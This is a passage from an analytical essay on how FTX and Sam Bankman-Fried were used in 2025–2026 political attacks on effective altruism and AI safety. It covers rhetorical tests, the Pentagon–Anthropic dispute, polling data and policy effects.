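If the expert only repeats what the first speaker said, that adds no evidence, and the reader should stay at 50% or 33%. Most real cases fall between repetition and full independence. Hinton and Bengio may have owed some of their arguments to the movement, but they were extremely well qualified to judge them. Their support should count for less than that of someone who reached the same conclusion independently, but for much more than that of someone who only repeated it.

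Even a reader who decides that the first speaker's word is worthless should only go back to 20%. To end up lower, the reader would have to think that the speaker was more likely to give the warning if AI were safe than if it were dangerous. Going down to 10% would require a ratio of about 0.44, which means the speaker would be more than twice as likely to give the warning if AI were safe. Nothing about FTX suggests that this is true. The argument from association requires an even lower ratio, since it assumes that the warning proves there is no danger.

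Multiplying by 4 for every worried researcher would also be a mistake. Five independent experts with ratios of 4 would raise the reader's estimate from 20% to 99.6%, but the 1,580 in the survey can't be that independent, because they read the same papers and hear the same talks. Experts who disagree count as well. If LeCun's confidence that AI won't destroy humanity has a ratio of one quarter, it lowers the 80% to 50% and the 67% to 33%. A reader who discounts the warnings because of donors' interests should probably discount LeCun's reassurance too, since he runs an AI company worth $3 billion, according to Alexander.

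## FTX in political attacks on AI safety, 2024 to 2026

By the end of 2025, some of the most prominent attacks on effective altruism came from the American government. President Trump's administration wanted companies to build AI quickly, and the movement's donors had paid for much of the work arguing that this was dangerous. Some of the attackers brought up Sam Bankman-Fried, though the most senior officials generally didn't.

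By then, the public was slowly forgetting Bankman-Fried and FTX, so anyone who brought up the company in an argument about AI did so deliberately.

### Four tests for rhetorical use

Four tests help to distinguish rhetorical use of FTX from a genuine objection:

1. **Prior opposition.** The speaker opposed the position beforehand.
2. **No new fact.** The mention adds nothing that wasn't already public.
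3. **Allies' ties.** The speaker ignores similar ties on their own side.
4. **Deletion.** The argument stands or falls the same without FTX.

The most useful test of an attack that mentions FTX is whether the argument is just as strong without it. If it is, the mention is probably there for its effect on the audience. A critic's prior opposition isn't enough to show this, because a longtime opponent can find good new evidence. Ignoring allies' ties is also a weak sign, since nearly everyone in politics does it.

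An attack can meet all four tests and still be right about something. The tests help explain why FTX comes up in the argument, but not whether the warnings about AI should be believed.

### Attacks that mentioned Bankman-Fried

David Sacks, a venture capitalist then advising Trump on AI and cryptocurrency, claimed in November 2025 that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" had manufactured the public's distrust of AI. *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that Sacks relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, which attributed more than $1 billion of spending on existential risk from AI to a small group of donors. She named Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn, Vitalik Buterin and Bankman-Fried.

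The use of Bankman-Fried here fairly clearly meets all four tests. Sacks had long wanted light regulation of technology, and FTX's grants had been public for years. He objected to rich people shaping the debate about AI, though he came from venture capital, which has much to gain from light rules. The argument hardly depends on FTX, whose fund gave AI safety at most about $40 million, or 4% of the $1 billion. Weiss-Blatt herself called Open Philanthropy "by far" the largest donor. By November 2025, Bankman-Fried had been unable to pay for anyone's campaign for three years.

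Sacks's other evidence was a poll in which 83% of people in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39% in the United States. He blamed "propaganda money" for the difference. But the two countries differ in their politics, press and recent economic growth, so the poll can't show that donors caused the gap.

The conservative site HotAir emphasized FTX much more. In *Sam Bankman-Fried Is the Spiritual (and Financial) Godfather of Anthropic AI*, Strom (2026) wrote on 18 September that Bankman-Fried had led a funding round that supplied much of Anthropic's initial funding. Strom called the AI safety groups "a clan" that shared friends, financial interests and an ideology. The article also reproduced a post accusing Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, of copying Bankman-Fried's tactics to win a "regulatory monopoly".

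Strom had attacked what he called the "anti-AI propaganda campaign" a week earlier. Anthropic had announced the funding round in April 2022. Strom described Bankman-Fried as one of the Democrats' largest donors but did not mention Bankman-Fried's claim that he had secretly given as much to Republicans.

The deletion test gives a less clear result. Bankman-Fried did lobby for rules that would have suited his own business, and a comparison with Anthropic's lobbying has to include him. But whether Anthropic's proposals would hurt its rivals depends on their content, which someone could investigate without knowing who Bankman-Fried was. "Godfather" is also an exaggeration. Anthropic had raised $124 million before FTX invested, and FTX no longer owned a stake in the company by 2026.

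A memo that circulated in the White House later that month is a purer example. Curi and Caputo (2026) reported in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* that one of Trump's political advisers outside the White House had written it. The memo claimed that effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline", described Amodei's personal ties to the movement as "The Anthropic knot", and listed ideas that conservatives might find alarming, including veganism and legal protections for digital minds.

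The memo also mentioned Bankman-Fried but didn't connect him with any of these ideas. The argument would have been the same without him, so the author presumably included him because he makes the movement look bad.

### Attacks that left FTX out

Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, attacked Anthropic in a post on X on 27 February 2026 after the company refused to let the military use its AI model, Claude, without restrictions. Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) explains that months of negotiations had stalled over two exceptions the company wanted, for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons.

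In the post, Hegseth accused Anthropic of "arrogance and betrayal" and of trying to gain a veto over military operations. He wrote that the company had hidden behind the "sanctimonious rhetoric of 'effective altruism'", and joked about "defective altruism". He then ordered his department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which would stop military contractors from doing business with it. The post's full text is on the Effective Altruism Forum under the title *Department of War*, the administration's name for the Defense Department.

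Hegseth's post didn't mention FTX or Bankman-Fried, so it isn't a rhetorical use of FTX. His references to effective altruism would also fail the deletion test, because without them the two parties would still have been arguing about the same two exceptions.

Effective altruism itself became a target in September 2026. Amodei had just called on the leading American AI companies to slow down together, and chip stocks fell, according to *What's the Matter With Effective Altruism?* (Futrelle, 2026). On 14 September, Trump called fears of an AI takeover a "hoax". That week the Pentagon's technology office posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X with a photograph of Trump raising his fist.

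Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from an ideology that was "pretty dystopian" (Scribner, 2026, *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*). A separate post from 16 September promised that the United States would "NEVER be an effective altruist country" (Mathur, 2026, *P(doom)*). *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) described the posts as part of a campaign that cast effective altruists as the enemy.

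None of these posts named FTX. The Pentagon had also rejected the warnings before it began posting about the movement. Claims Journal's *Top Pentagon Official Rejects Anthropic Researcher's AI Warning* (2026) reported this rejection on 11 September, several days before the "Americanism" post.

These officials may have left FTX out because they were angry with Anthropic over things it had done that year, and they may also have thought that few people remembered FTX. Reporters brought it up anyway, because very few Americans knew what effective altruism was and articles about the Pentagon's post had to explain it. Scribner's explanation described Bankman-Fried as the movement's former "standard bearer". Readers could therefore learn about the fraud from coverage of an attack that hadn't mentioned it, just as readers of Politico's 2023 investigation had learned about it from half a sentence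 of background.

Attacks on the movement's people in government did not always rely on FTX either. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* objected to the Horizon fellowship mainly because of its funding from Open Philanthropy and its founders' earlier jobs. Politico had made much the same case two years earlier.

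### Critics on the left and within AI safety

Futrelle, in the left-wing magazine The Nation, calls the administration's story about effective altruism a conspiracy theory, but the article's main photograph shows Bankman-Fried, captioned as the movement's "fraud-addled poster boy". *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* (Gyauch-Lewis, 2026), in The New Republic, also begins with FTX and argues that the movement gave Silicon Valley's elite an excuse for hoarding wealth. Mathur, in Imperial College London's student newspaper, cites Bankman-Fried as a prominent collaborator of the careers charity 80,000 Hours.

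These mentions added no new facts, and the writers' main arguments did not depend on them. But a fraudulent billionaire is a more relevant example for them than for the White House memo, because they were complaining about the power of billionaires. Futrelle and Mathur were also more even-handed, criticizing the people pushing to build AI faster as well as those who wanted to slow down. It is harder to tell whether each of them distrusted the movement before FTX failed.

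Some Democrats in the technology industry also disliked effective altruism. Curi and Caputo quoted a Democratic donor who called its beliefs "crazy" and dangerous. The donor had invested in an AI company, so this opinion, like Sacks's, fitted the speaker's financial interests.

Critics closer to AI safety relied even less on FTX. The blogger Venkatesh Rao, who has friends in the movement, worried that it was gaining too much power over AI. *EA Safety* (Rao, 2026) argues that the movement's members are good at expressing uncertainty as a number but bad at doubting the model that produced it. For example, someone might carefully lower an estimate from 80% to 60% without asking whether another moral tradition would reject the whole calculation. FTX could illustrate this criticism, but the argument is just as strong without that example.

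Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, complains that the movement has become too close to AI companies and too willing to let AI take over the future. The same website, AI Frontiers, published an essay by Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, warning that utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction for the sake of a universe full of happy AIs. Neither criticism depends on Bankman-Fried, and citing him would have been awkward for Hendrycks, since FTX had sent his organization $6.5 million.

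| Attack or criticism | Date | Mentions FTX or Bankman-Fried? | Tests it meets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sacks's "Doomer Industrial Complex" | November 2025 | Yes, through a list of donors | All four |
| Hegseth's post about Anthropic | 27 February 2026 | No | Not applicable |
| The Pentagon's "Americanism" post | Mid-September 2026 | No | Not applicable |
| Strom's "godfather" article | 18 September 2026 | Yes, as its main subject | Prior opposition, no new fact, allies' ties; deletion only in part |
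| Futrelle's essay | 23 September 2026 | Yes | No new fact, deletion |
| The White House memo | Reported 24 September 2026 | Yes | No new fact, deletion, and almost certainly prior opposition |

### From FTX's money to Anthropic's

By late 2026 critics were less likely to ask who had taken money from FTX, as they had in 2023, than who would get rich from Anthropic. Curi and Caputo reported that the company was preparing for what could be the largest stock market launch ever, and Mathur noted that Tallinn might make billions of dollars from his shares. Tallinn, one of the main donors to AI safety, told people at the United Nations that he was "completely terrified" of where the industry was heading. He said he had invested because of that fear and not for profit, and Mathur was inclined to believe him.

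Anthropic's wealth is a better basis for criticism than FTX's old grants. FTX had no money left to influence anyone, whereas Anthropic's shareholders in 2026 have a financial interest in what governments do next.

It's less clear which way that interest pushes people. Sacks argued that companies like Anthropic exaggerate the danger to get rules that hurt their competitors. Williams makes nearly the opposite complaint, that effective altruists are too close to the industry to stop it. Suppose a donor owns $1 billion of Anthropic shares. Strict licensing that kept out new competitors might raise the value of the shares, but an agreement to stop building more powerful models would probably lower it a lot. The donor would have a motive to support the first policy and oppose the second, whatever they thought about extinction.

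A critic has to say which policy the money is supposed to be buying. It would be odd for people trying to make money from Anthropic to campaign for a halt to its main business, but less odd for them to support moderate regulation and insist that Anthropic was the right company to build dangerous technology.

Mentioning FTX still helped these arguments by making the new complaint sound like a continuation of the old scandal. Strom's "godfather" label suggests that something about the fraud survives in Anthropic, but the financial connection had ended when the estate sold its Anthropic shares to repay FTX's creditors.

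### Is it a single network?

The memo's "knot" and Strom's "clan" both suggest that Anthropic, the safety nonprofits and their donors work as one group. They do have connections. For example, Amodei's sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, is married to a former head of Open Philanthropy.

In November 2026, the Center for AI Safety organized a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), the statement accuses Anthropic of warning about AI that can improve itself while racing to build it first. The organizers also cited Anthropic's decision in February to drop its commitment to pause unilaterally. The signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want to speed up AI, and included Max Tegmark, who runs the Future of Life Institute. The statement had more than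 1,000 signatures by 24 November, according to the Center's newsletter.

The Center and Anthropic had both received millions of dollars from FTX, and Amodei had signed the Center's statement about extinction in 2023. But the Center told the public that Anthropic was unsafe just before a sale of shares that would make Anthropic's owners rich. It would hardly have done so if the two were still working together, so this is strong evidence against the idea of a group with common financial interests.

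The Center's public opposition to Anthropic makes the idea of a single network less plausible. Allies do sometimes quarrel, but conspirators are unlikely to try to stop each other in public. Someone who believes in the network could reply that the Center was only pretending to be independent, but if its support for Anthropic would have been proof of a plot, its opposition can't also be proof.

The statement is weaker evidence about the past. The Center and Anthropic may have been much closer in 2023, when they shared donors and were both trying to persuade governments that AI was dangerous. Open Philanthropy recommended its exit grant to the Center that October, and the Center and Anthropic have had three years to diverge. By 2026 they clearly disagreed about whether anyone should be building this technology.

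### Whether the attacks changed public opinion

A majority of Americans were worried about AI when the September campaign began. The main evidence is a Politico poll reported in The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). Public First conducted the poll online with 2,064 American adults from 13 to 15 September. About 17% thought it almost certain that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one, a total of 63%.

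Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, a Fortune article, used the 63% figure to suggest that anti-AI feeling had grown since the campaign began. The poll can't show that, for several reasons:

- The interviews began the day before Trump's "hoax" remark and ended within about a day of the Pentagon's first post, so many respondents probably answered before they had heard of either.
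- It was a single poll, with no earlier round that asked the same people or used the same question.
- Amodei's call for a slowdown was in the news at the same time, and Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, notes that Elon Musk and Sam Altman had endorsed it. Any rise in fear could have come from them.
- Neither report of the poll mentions a question about effective altruism or FTX.

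An older poll also gives a reason to doubt that fear had risen much. BusinessWorld reported a Reuters/Ipsos survey from May 2023 in which 61% of Americans believed AI could threaten civilization. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since threatening civilization isn't the same as destroying humanity, but these two polls alone give little reason to think that opinion had moved in either direction.

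Most respondents to the Politico poll were less cynical about the warnings than Sacks was. About half thought AI leaders sincerely believed that the technology could kill everyone, and 26% thought they were saying it as marketing.

According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% by September 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%.

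If conservatives' concern had risen as much as liberals', it would have reached 64% (45 + 19), 20 points above its actual level. Attacks from the right may have prevented some of that rise. But conservatives may also have been following Trump's general enthusiasm for AI, and liberals may have become more afraid of AI because his administration was promoting it. The 2023 figures are more informative about FTX itself. Conservatives were at least as worried as liberals in the year of Bankman-Fried's trial, although he was known as a Democratic donor.

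Later polls found that concern was still widespread once the campaign was under way.

| Poll | Published or conducted | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Economist/YouGov | 18–21 September 2026 | 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious |
| Quinnipiac | 30 September 2026 | 73% were concerned about a threat to human survival; 86% wanted independent safety standards for AI companies |
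| AP-NORC | 8 October 2026 | 64% said AI was developing too fast; about 80% wanted it kept under human control |

These figures come from YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). They make it very unlikely that the attacks had persuaded most of the public to stop worrying about AI. The attacks may have had a smaller effect, particularly among Republicans. The polls can't be compared closely because each asked a different question.

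People can also fear AI without supporting the policies of the people the campaign attacked. In the Politico poll, 63% saw at least a moderate risk, but only 48% wanted to pause development. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* likewise found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

A randomized experiment could measure the effect of the Pentagon's posts, but researchers would learn little about FTX's effect unless they also tested a version that mentioned Bankman-Fried.

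### Contracts, appointments and rules

The administration's hostility affected Anthropic much more clearly than it affected public opinion. Trump announced that the whole federal government would stop using Anthropic's products. *Anthropic’s Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, calls this ban "legally dubious". Breaking Defense reported that Hegseth's designation barred practically any company that did business with the Pentagon from working with Anthropic. The Pentagon itself planned to stop using Anthropic's services within six months.

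Anthropic faced these serious measures because it refused to accept the Pentagon's terms. A company with no ties to effective altruism would probably have been punished for the same refusal. Hegseth used the movement's name as an insult, which perhaps made it easier to present a contract dispute as a fight with an ideology.

On the day of the announcement, Senator Chris Coons, the senior Democrat on the Senate subcommittee that handles defense spending, called Anthropic's two restrictions "commonsense policies" and said the designation made Americans less safe (Office of Senator Chris Coons, *Ranking Member Coons statement on Pentagon–Anthropic dispute*, 2026). In late August a federal judge ruled for Anthropic and against Hegseth and his department. Calvert (2026), in *Anthropic’s Win Exposes the Dangers of Hollow National Security Claims*, used the case to criticize officials for making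 flimsy claims about national security and berating companies on social media.

Anthropic also lost some access. Months before the September memo, its staff asked about a meeting between Amodei and Trump, and White House officials advised against it. One official told Curi and Caputo that Amodei was "a little too weird" for the president. Allies of the White House also complained that the company employed too many Democrats and Californians. The reported reasons don't include FTX, and they would have been enough to limit Anthropic's access without it.

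The record on appointments is more favorable to the movement. The Washington Examiner reported that Horizon had placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices, six in Democratic ones, and others in the White House and the Defense and Commerce departments. Many of its fellows later got permanent jobs. The conservative Heritage Foundation had also recruited from the program. Republican offices had accepted Horizon's fellows despite years of stories about effective altruist money, though these placements can't show what happened after the September campaign.

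Jim Banks, a Republican senator from Indiana, hosted one of the fellows. During the fellowship, his office and the office of Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic senator, drafted letters raising concerns about the chipmaker Nvidia's relationship with China. Banks later introduced a bill to give American customers priority over foreign ones in buying advanced AI chips, and legislators added it to the Senate's annual defense bill. Many effective altruists support limits on chip exports to China, but so do national security conservatives. Banks's office didn't respond when the Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped shape the bill.

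Forlini reported that opponents of regulation hoped to discredit fears about AI before those fears led to legislation. It's hard to find a rule that failed because of this effort. The administration opposed strict regulation because it feared falling behind China and hurting the stock market, and both reasons would have applied without Bankman-Fried's donations.
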